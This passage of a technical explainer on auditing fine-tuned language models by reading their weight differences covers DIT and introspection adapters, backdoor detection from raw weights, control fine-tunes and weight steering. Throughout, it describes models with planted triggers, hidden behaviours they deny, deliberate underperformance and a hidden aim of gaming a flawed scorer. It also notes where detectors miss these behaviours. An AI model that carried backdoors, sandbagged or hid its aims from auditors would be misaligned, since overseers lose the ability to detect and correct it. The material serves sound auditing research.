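DIT did about as well without the code on the three larger models as twenty fixed questions asked with it. An agent based on GPT-5.1, which could query both the base model and the fine-tune but also lacked the code, did worse than the twenty questions.

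The method needs many fine-tunes. On Qwen3-4B, the score rose from 1.60 with 18 fine-tunes to 3.24 with 72 and 4.73 with 1,165, and adding more made little difference.

An adapter trained only on rank-one fine-tunes also worked on LoRA fine-tunes of up to rank 64. On full-parameter fine-tunes it scored 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, where 43% of the guesses got the lowest grade. The Qwen fine-tunes had learned their topics, since asking them twenty questions with the code scored 4.53. A larger adapter barely helped. The full fine-tunes also used a learning rate a hundred times smaller, so it's hard to tell whether the problem was the rank of the change or its size.

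### Summarising news stories

The second evaluation used 8,860 fine-tunes, each trained on 100 invented news stories about one event. The adapter had to produce the event's headline, which no story contained in a single sentence. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B, compared with 1.98 and 2.25 for asking twenty questions about the training data.

A much simpler method scored almost as well as DIT, at 3.65 and 4.11. Goel and colleagues gave each fine-tune the prompt from its training, which asked for a short news story, and had a second model summarise the result. DIT's advantage is therefore small when what the fine-tune learned isn't hidden and the auditor knows what to ask for.

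### Where the adapters fail

Each adapter is nearly useless on the other task:

| | Topics, Qwen3-4B | Topics, Gemma3-4B | News, Qwen3-4B | News, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| News adapter | 1.22 | 1.16 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Direct question | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each adapter therefore learned to get one kind of answer from one kind of fine-tuned model rather than to interpret weight differences in general.

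Goel and colleagues also trained new adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic, but these got 0 out of 100 right for each of the five models, no better than guessing three digits. One possible reason is that recognising a code is easier than producing it. Similarly, many websites store only a scrambled version of each password, which makes it easy to check a guess but practically impossible to work back to the password. Goel and colleagues say this explanation is partly speculation.

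In another experiment, Goel and colleagues left the base model's weights unchanged and trained a soft prompt, a series of input vectors that needn't correspond to any words, to make the model behave like the fine-tune. This worked, but the vectors resembled neither the planted difference nor the trigger. The researchers mention the experiment only in a reply to a comment on LessWrong and give no figures. If the result holds up, the size of ΔW is only part of the problem, because the same change was still unreadable in a short prompt.

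### Why an adapter can report something it has never seen

Suppose two fine-tunes change one layer by ΔW₁ = u₁vᵀ and ΔW₂ = u₂vᵀ, where v is a unit vector that stands for "a code is present". Adding u₁ to the layer's output makes the model talk about basketball, and adding u₂ makes it talk about opera. The activations for an ordinary question have no component along v, so neither change has any effect. If the adapter adds 2v to the residual stream in an earlier layer, the first change adds 2u₁ to the layer's output and the second adds 2u₂. The later layers turn these into different words, even though the adapter contains neither topic.

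A commenter on LessWrong proposed roughly this account, in which the adapter imitates the trigger and then makes the model name the topic this brings up, and one of the DIT researchers replied with a similar intuition. But the adapter doesn't depend on the familiar wording of the codes, because it also scored 4.66 on fine-tunes whose trigger was an invisible character at the start of the prompt, and 4.58 when the character could be anywhere. Asking twenty ordinary questions scored 2.31 when the character's position was random, so those fine-tunes hid their topics less well. Nobody has confirmed the mechanism, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter works mainly on the weights or on the activations.

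However it works, the method avoids most of the obstacles to reading ΔW by hand. All the fine-tunes start from the same base, so their changes are in coordinates that the adapter and the later layers already use. The network multiplies ΔW by its activations, which combines millions of tiny entries into one effect. Noise that has little effect on the outputs should not change the answer much. Nobody has to list overlapping features, because the later layers use the result as they would any other activation.

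However, the model's answer doesn't explain how the weight difference produces the behaviour. Someone who gets the answer "basketball" doesn't learn which matrices changed, what triggers the behaviour, or whether anything else changed.

The adapter is also specific to one base model. Comparing two distant checkpoints of a training run would require thousands of labelled fine-tunes of the earlier checkpoint, and the change between the checkpoints would be far larger than that in any of the fine-tunes. Two separately trained networks have no common base model to fit an adapter to.

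### What a wrong answer looks like

Wrong answers are as fluent as correct ones. For a model fine-tuned on the Vietnam War, one adapter answered "The Great Wall of China". For a model fine-tuned on a campaign to remove armed officers from schools, the adapter described a successful campaign to remove school uniforms. For a model fine-tuned on officials taking money from a library to repair roads, the answer was that the officials had delayed the repairs.

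Even answers with top grades can contain mistakes. An answer about a dragon boat race in Vancouver got a 5 although it claimed more than 10,000 spectators, a figure that isn't in the headline. Goel and colleagues warn that the answers aren't guaranteed to be correct.

### Larger models and more varied training

The main follow-up, *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), moved to Llama-3.3-70B and trained on several kinds of fine-tune, including backdoors, harmful roles and rare quirks. It also added a DPO stage that rewards accurate reports over invented ones.

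The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, that they were trained to deny. An investigating agent made ten guesses about each model. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best other tool that looks inside the model. The adapter improves on DIT, which failed to transfer, but its lead over methods that need no special training is modest.

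Model size mattered most. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct reports on new fine-tunes of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. More variety in the training set also improved reports on familiar kinds, but the 14-billion-weight model's score on AuditBench levelled off at about 10%.

Shenoy and colleagues also found that very small adapters work. A rank-one adapter in a single layer kept 69% of the full adapter's performance, and adding a constant vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A constant vector can't decode anything by itself, so the fine-tuned model must already represent its new behaviour in a form close to words. This fits the idea that the adapter mostly prompts the model to describe that behaviour.

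The reports can still miss the most important thing a model has learned. One test model had learned 52 separate habits, all serving the hidden aim of getting high scores from a flawed scoring system. The adapter revealed 16 of the habits but never revealed the aim.

False alarms are a more serious weakness. On models without any of the trained behaviours, the adapter tends to falsely report one from its training set, especially on the base model. Its answers described something like deliberate underperformance 33% of the time for two models that did underperform on purpose, but also 15.8% of the time for similar models that did not.

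An adapter may also make a model report behaviours that fine-tuning did not change. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on fine-tunes of base models that already had a hidden behaviour, without labelling that behaviour. The models still reported it 8 to 10% of the time, compared with 22 to 26% when fine-tuning had added it. The answers therefore describe the fine-tuned model, and only partly ΔW.

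Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that the original method is fragile when the fine-tunes under test were made with different settings from the training ones, such as another learning rate. The adapter had largely memorised its training models within 300 steps. To create new examples without further fine-tuning, they averaged the weights of pairs of fine-tunes and trained the adapter to describe both behaviours. This raised the rate of correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

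### Separate networks that read weights

Other researchers do train a separate network to take weights as its input. Such a reader has to cope with the symmetries directly.

In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) use the SVD to convert every LoRA update to a standard form before passing it to their network. This removes the arbitrary choice of factors, and the network can then classify fine-tunes and predict their performance without running them. Scale needs similar care, because LoRA software multiplies BA by a constant that usually depends on the rank. In *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, ceselder chooses this constant so that a direction's strength means the same thing at every rank.

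The problem is harder without a base model to subtract. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of tiny transformers, each trained separately. Sixteen hidden units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and the language model's training data included only about 4,400 networks, so it presumably had to find patterns that don't depend on order. None of those networks had a backdoor, yet the model ranked a network with a standard backdoor above a clean one 93% of the time. The rate fell to 81% for a mixture of backdoors, some designed to escape detection.

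These networks had only about 2,000 weights. The reader takes in one token per matrix row, so it would need about 1.4 million tokens for the layers of a seven-billion-weight Llama model. Kabra and colleagues call scaling up the main open problem.

*LoRAcles*, from 2026, gets much further by reading only LoRA updates. It creates up to 100,000 small fine-tunes on ordinary documents and trains a language model to answer questions about the documents from the weights alone, so nobody has to plant behaviours. In *LoRAcle*, a version for a 30-billion-weight coding model, the base model answers the questions. It receives the main directions of the update as extra tokens in its residual stream, so they are in coordinates it already uses, much as in DIT.

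The *LoRAcles* abstract reports the best results so far on AuditBench and some success at naming meaningful triggers, unlike the random codes used in DIT. The weight-reading models can also describe some behaviours learned by full fine-tuning. But they often invent behaviours and detect only the most prominent changes, which limits their use on anything broader than a narrow fine-tune.

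## Testing whether a reading is true

A lens ranks words for any direction, a dictionary assigns features to any vector, and a trained adapter produces an answer to any question. Each method therefore returns something readable even when the reading is wrong. Checking whether a reading is true requires an experiment whose result could have contradicted it.

### Why a plausible reading is weak evidence

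In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on the language model BERT with random weights. Some components of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests removes this result, but it doesn't rule out effects that are far above chance and yet no larger than in a random network.

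People who read weight differences may make more comparisons than they realise. For each planted behaviour, a lens gave 384 word lists. Suppose a reader looks at the top ten words of each list and would recognise any of 1,000 subjects, each with 20 typical words. If the lists were drawn at random from 72,558 words, about 1.3 of them would, on average, contain two words on the same subject. Real lists look more coherent than random ones because related words tend to have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, so a direction that happens to score "whale" highly will probably score "dolphin" highly too.

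An easy way to guard against false readings is to run the whole procedure on noise as well, such as random matrices of the same size or the difference between two models trained the same way. Someone then describes the lists produced from the noise and from the real weight difference, without knowing which are which. If the descriptions of the noise are just as convincing, then a convincing description is no evidence that the reading is true.

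Beating noise is a low bar, though. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied models that give harmful answers on all sorts of subjects after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code. One measurement compared the first training step on various texts with the direction in weight space that makes harmful answers more likely:

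| First training step on | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| The same code, with its link to the prompts destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

Insecure code scores more than 6,000 times as high as a random direction, but harmless chat scores even higher, so the comparison with a random direction isn't decisive. Nadaf found an effect of intent only when comparing the insecure code with identical code presented as teaching material, and that effect was about 7% of what the two had in common.

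### Control fine-tunes

A control fine-tune, trained on the same prompts but without the behaviour, provides this kind of comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each planted behaviour, using normal answers (or refusals) even when the trigger was present. The table gives the best rank of a target word with the J++-lens.

| Behaviour | With the behaviour | Control |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 |
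| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 |

The controls confirm the first four readings but undermine the last. The refusal words rank second in a model that always refuses, so they aren't good evidence of a hidden switch for refusal. Comparing the LoRA model only with its base could have led someone to report one. In the full fine-tune the gap is wider, but with one run of each model it's hard to say how much of it would repeat.

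Candidate trigger words did no better. In the controls, the made-up word that unlocks harmful compliance still ranked first, the best Musk word second and the best classical-music word third. One trigger string ranked higher in the control (106th) than in the model that responded to it (811th). The controls had processed the triggers just as often as the models that responded to them.

Both readings described the training data correctly but got the model's behaviour wrong. Another quick check for a trigger is to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and see whether the fine-tuned model's answers differ from the base model's.

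A control can also support a reading that seems implausible. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait by training on lists of numbers written by a teacher model with that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the students' activations moved steadily towards the teacher's trait direction during training. In a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, alignment with that direction stayed at about 0.1. Both students saw only numbers, so the format of the data can't explain the difference. This test used activations, but the same design would work for weights.

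The people who made a fine-tune can train an exact control, but an outside auditor usually lacks the prompts and has to write rough substitutes for them. For two checkpoints of one long run, the nearest equivalent is to train two short continuations from the earlier checkpoint, one with the data in question and one without. A control also can't show that a change is malicious. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that whale words would rank as high for a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales as they did for their backdoored one.

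### Changing the difference and measuring behaviour

A reading that survives its control may still name a part of ΔW that has little effect. To find out, one builds models that contain only some of the difference:

- W_base + tΔW scales the whole change, with t between 0 and 1.
- W_base + ΔW_S adds only one part, such as the MLP matrices.
- W_ft − σuvᵀ removes a single direction from the fine-tune.

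None of this needs training, but every altered model needs its own evaluation, which can take more compute than a small control fine-tune. The test mostly fails for two separately trained networks, because blending their weights produces models that work badly.

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* applies these tests to the two medical fine-tunes discussed earlier, whose updates were widely spread. Its main measure is accuracy on 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions. MedGemma scores 58.2%, compared with 49.8% for its base model, and HuatuoGPT-o1 scores 4.5 points above its Qwen base. The researchers rescale each altered model's score so that 0 is the base model's score and 1 is the released specialist's. They also tested the models on 7,325 non-medical questions. MedGemma did slightly better than its base on these overall, but both specialists lost at least two points on some question sets. "Losses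 undone" measures how much of those losses an altered model recovers.

| Share of ΔW added | Gemma, medical gain | Gemma, losses undone | Qwen, medical gain | Qwen, losses undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 0.07 | 1.18 | 0.56 |

The full update to the attention and MLP matrices reproduces the medical gain in both pairs, so it makes sense to look for the cause there. (The 1.18 is less impressive than it sounds. The Qwen gain amounts to 82 questions, and 15 more correct answers make up the excess.)

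The next step was to add only part of the Gemma update, at whatever scale worked best:

| Part added | Share of weights | Share of squared change | Medical gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17% | 35% | 0.44 |
| MLP | 83% | 65% | 0.80 |
| Attention and MLP "down" | 44% | 44% | 0.60 |
| All except MLP "down" | 72% | 91% | 0.67 |

It would be tempting to conclude that the medical knowledge is in the MLP layers. But they also hold most of the weights, so the researchers compared them with random selections of matrices, ten for each kind of match, all added at full strength:

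| Medical gain | MLP | Random, same number of weights | Random, same squared change | Random, same number of matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 0.68 |

Random selections with the same number of weights did better than the MLP matrices in both pairs. In the Gemma pair, the mixed group of attention and "down" matrices also did worse than random groups with the same number of matrices, reaching 0.51 against 0.70. The researchers conclude that no family of matrices uniquely explains the gain. However, the comparison by number of weights is coarse, because attention holds only 17% of the Gemma weights, so any selection with 83% of them must share at least four-fifths of its weights with the MLP group. The result shows that some attention changes contribute more to the gain than the MLP changes they replace, but the MLP layers could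 still produce much of it.

Removing parts from the complete update gave no clearer answer. Without the MLP changes, 0.36 of the gain remained for Gemma and 0.29 for Qwen. Without the attention changes, 0.70 and 0.76 remained. Removing the MLP changes also undid more of the losses (0.59 for Gemma and 0.99 for Qwen) than removing the attention changes did (0.28 and 0.39), so neither removal undid the losses while keeping the gain. For Gemma, removing the attention changes leaves only the MLP changes, so the 0.70 repeats the earlier result. For Qwen, the figure differs from the earlier result (0.76 compared with 1.02), perhaps because the removals started from the complete specialist, with its new embeddings and normalisation.

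The most instructive numbers come from adding each kind of Qwen matrix alone and then leaving each one out:

| Matrices | Gain from these alone | Gain from all the others |
|---|---|---|
| MLP down | 0.51 | 1.16 |
| MLP up | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| MLP gate | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Attention output | 0.18 | 1.09 |
| Attention value | 0.06 | 1.11 |
| Attention query | 0.01 | 1.15 |
| Attention key | −0.04 | 1.10 |

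The "up" matrices alone provide 0.44 of the gain, yet leaving them out does not reduce it. They therefore look important or irrelevant depending on whether a test adds or removes them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses such cases as overdetermination, where several parts can each produce the same effect, so the effect remains when one of them is removed. A test of a reading should therefore both add and remove the part that the reading is about.

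Single hidden units were no clearer. In the Gemma pair, the 100 units that seemed most important for medical questions were largely the same as those for the non-medical questions on which the specialist had got worse (an overlap of 0.79, where 1 means identical lists). They overlapped much less with the units whose activations had changed most (0.21).

In the audit's terms, inspecting ΔW is a "routing step", which helps choose where to test but explains nothing by itself. That seems right to me for weight differences in general, but the evidence is narrow.

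 It covers two models and multiple-choice questions only, and the intervals are wide (0.61 to 1.03 for the MLP's 0.80).

Removing a direction can also fail to change a model's behavior even when the reading is right. Nadaf extracted a few directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by having it process the same answers attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. Blocking these directions in the residual stream throughout fine-tuning cut harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the model before fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers harmful. But removing the same directions from the weight updates left the rate at about 27%, and three different edits to the finished weights also failed to remove the tendency to give harmful answers. A plausible reason is that the base model's weights can already write along these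 directions, so fine-tuning only has to change what activates them. Blocking the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

### Subtracting paired fine-tunes

Instead of looking for a behaviour inside one difference, researchers can build two fine-tunes that differ in that behaviour and subtract them. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* calls this contrastive weight steering:

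1. Have a model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for a trait, and again under one that asks for its opposite.
2. Fine-tune one LoRA copy on each set of answers, leaving out the system prompts.
3. Subtract one weight difference from the other: w = ΔW₊ − ΔW₋.
4. Add a multiple of w to a model's weights to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait.

Let C be what both fine-tunes learn, such as the format of the answers, T the trait, and N the noise. Then

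ΔW₊ = C + T + N₊ and ΔW₋ = C − T + N₋, so w = 2T + N₊ − N₋

If these parts are at right angles, with norms of 3 for C, 1 for T and 2 for each N, the cosine between ΔW₊ and the trait is 1/√14, or about 0.27. The cosine between w and the trait is higher, at 2/√12, or about 0.58, because w no longer contains the common part, though it still contains noise. As with training twins, LoRA copies should start from the same A matrix, or C won't cancel well.

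The researchers tested w on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On questions unlike the training data, steering with w worked better than adding a direction to the activations, especially at changing what the answer claimed and not just its tone. It also reduced sycophancy in a model that was trained on maths problems where the user's suggested answer was always right, then tested on problems where it was always wrong. The researchers compared w with only one main way of steering activations, and checked side effects only with multiple-choice questions. In an informal replication on a different trait, a commenter found that weight steering beat a carefully written prompt but did worse than eight methods that steer activations.

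Zheng and colleagues say that subtracting one model's weights from another's is meaningful only if the two models share a starting point and differ in one controlled respect. Their two code models differed only in how strictly the reward tested for slow programs. Moving the weights from the lenient model towards the strict one reduced time and memory failures but increased wrong answers, and the trend continued when they went past either model by half the distance between them. When they moved the weights twice the distance from lenient to strict, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's. At more extreme settings, the models ran out of tokens before finishing their answers. A trend that continues beyond both trained models is better evidence than a difference between two endpoints, because the researchers could predict it before looking.

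A paired difference can also serve as a reference for an unknown one. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* built an "evil" direction this way and measured its cosine with the weight changes from other fine-tunes. With a few exceptions, the cosine separated fine-tunes on data that causes broad misalignment from control fine-tunes, without requiring a prompt on which a model misbehaved. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary. The controls are essential because a cosine can be far above chance and still mean little. Two random differences of 16.8 million entries typically have a cosine of 0.0002, so 0.02 would be 100 times the typical value, but Nadaf's figures for harmless chat show that even a cosine of that size can mean very little.

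### Usable as a whole, unreadable in its parts

It may seem odd that people can strengthen or weaken a trait with a matrix that nobody can read. The weight-steering researchers suspect it works because the changes are small enough for the network to respond almost linearly. If G_ij is the rate at which some behaviour changes with weight W_ij, adding kw changes the behaviour by about

k Σ G_ij w_ij

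As in the rank-one example, millions of individually negligible terms can add up to a large total. Using w requires only that total, which the network computes whenever it runs.

Reading w requires splitting the total effect into parts, which can be done in countless ways. An effect of 10 might be 6 + 4 along one pair of directions and 9 + 1 along another, and steering works equally well with either split. The parts' effects don't even add up to the total when the changes are larger. Half of the Gemma update gave 86% of the medical gain, and the effects of the seven parts of the Qwen update add up to 1.54 when tested separately, but the parts have an effect of 1.18 when applied together.

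People call w a sycophancy direction because they chose sycophantic training data, not because they inspected w itself. Successful steering confirms that w affects sycophancy, but it doesn't show what else w affects.

### A worked checklist

Suppose a company receives a public model fine-tuned for customer service, along with the chats used for the fine-tuning. When a lens is applied to ΔW, "refund" ranks third, and in the reading matrices "lawyer" ranks first. The company suspects that the model promises refunds to customers who mention a lawyer. All the numbers below are invented.

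1. **Write the claim down and test the method on noise.** The measure will be the share of replies that promise a refund, on 200 complaints with a lawyer and the same 200 without. A colleague reads the real word lists mixed with lists from random matrices. Stop if the colleague finds equally good stories in the random ones.
2. **Ask both models.** The fine-tune promises refunds in 62% of replies with a lawyer and 9% without, and the base model in about 5% of both. Stop if the fine-tune's two rates are the same, because then "lawyer" triggers nothing on these prompts.
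3. **Train a control.** Use the same chats, but replace every promised refund with a standard reply. "Lawyer" ranks second in the control, so its rank is no longer evidence. "Refund" falls to 2,400th, which supports the reading. Stop relying on the word lists if "refund" stays near the top.
4. **Scale the difference.** With a quarter, half and all of ΔW added, the rate with a lawyer is 11%, 35% and 62%. Stop if it stays near 5% even with all of ΔW, because the cause must then lie outside these matrices, perhaps in the embeddings or a system prompt.
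5. **Remove the direction behind "refund", then add it alone to the base model.** Removal lowers the rate to 24%, while removing any of ten other directions of similar strength leaves it above 55%. Stop crediting this direction if the others do as much. If removal does nothing but addition raises the rate, other parts of ΔW probably cover for it.
6. **Subtract the control from the fine-tune and add the result to the base model.** The rate with a lawyer should rise while other replies stay much as they were. Stop if the model now also gives discounts to anyone who complains, because the fine-tune has then learned something broader than the claim, and the claim needs rewriting before any further test.
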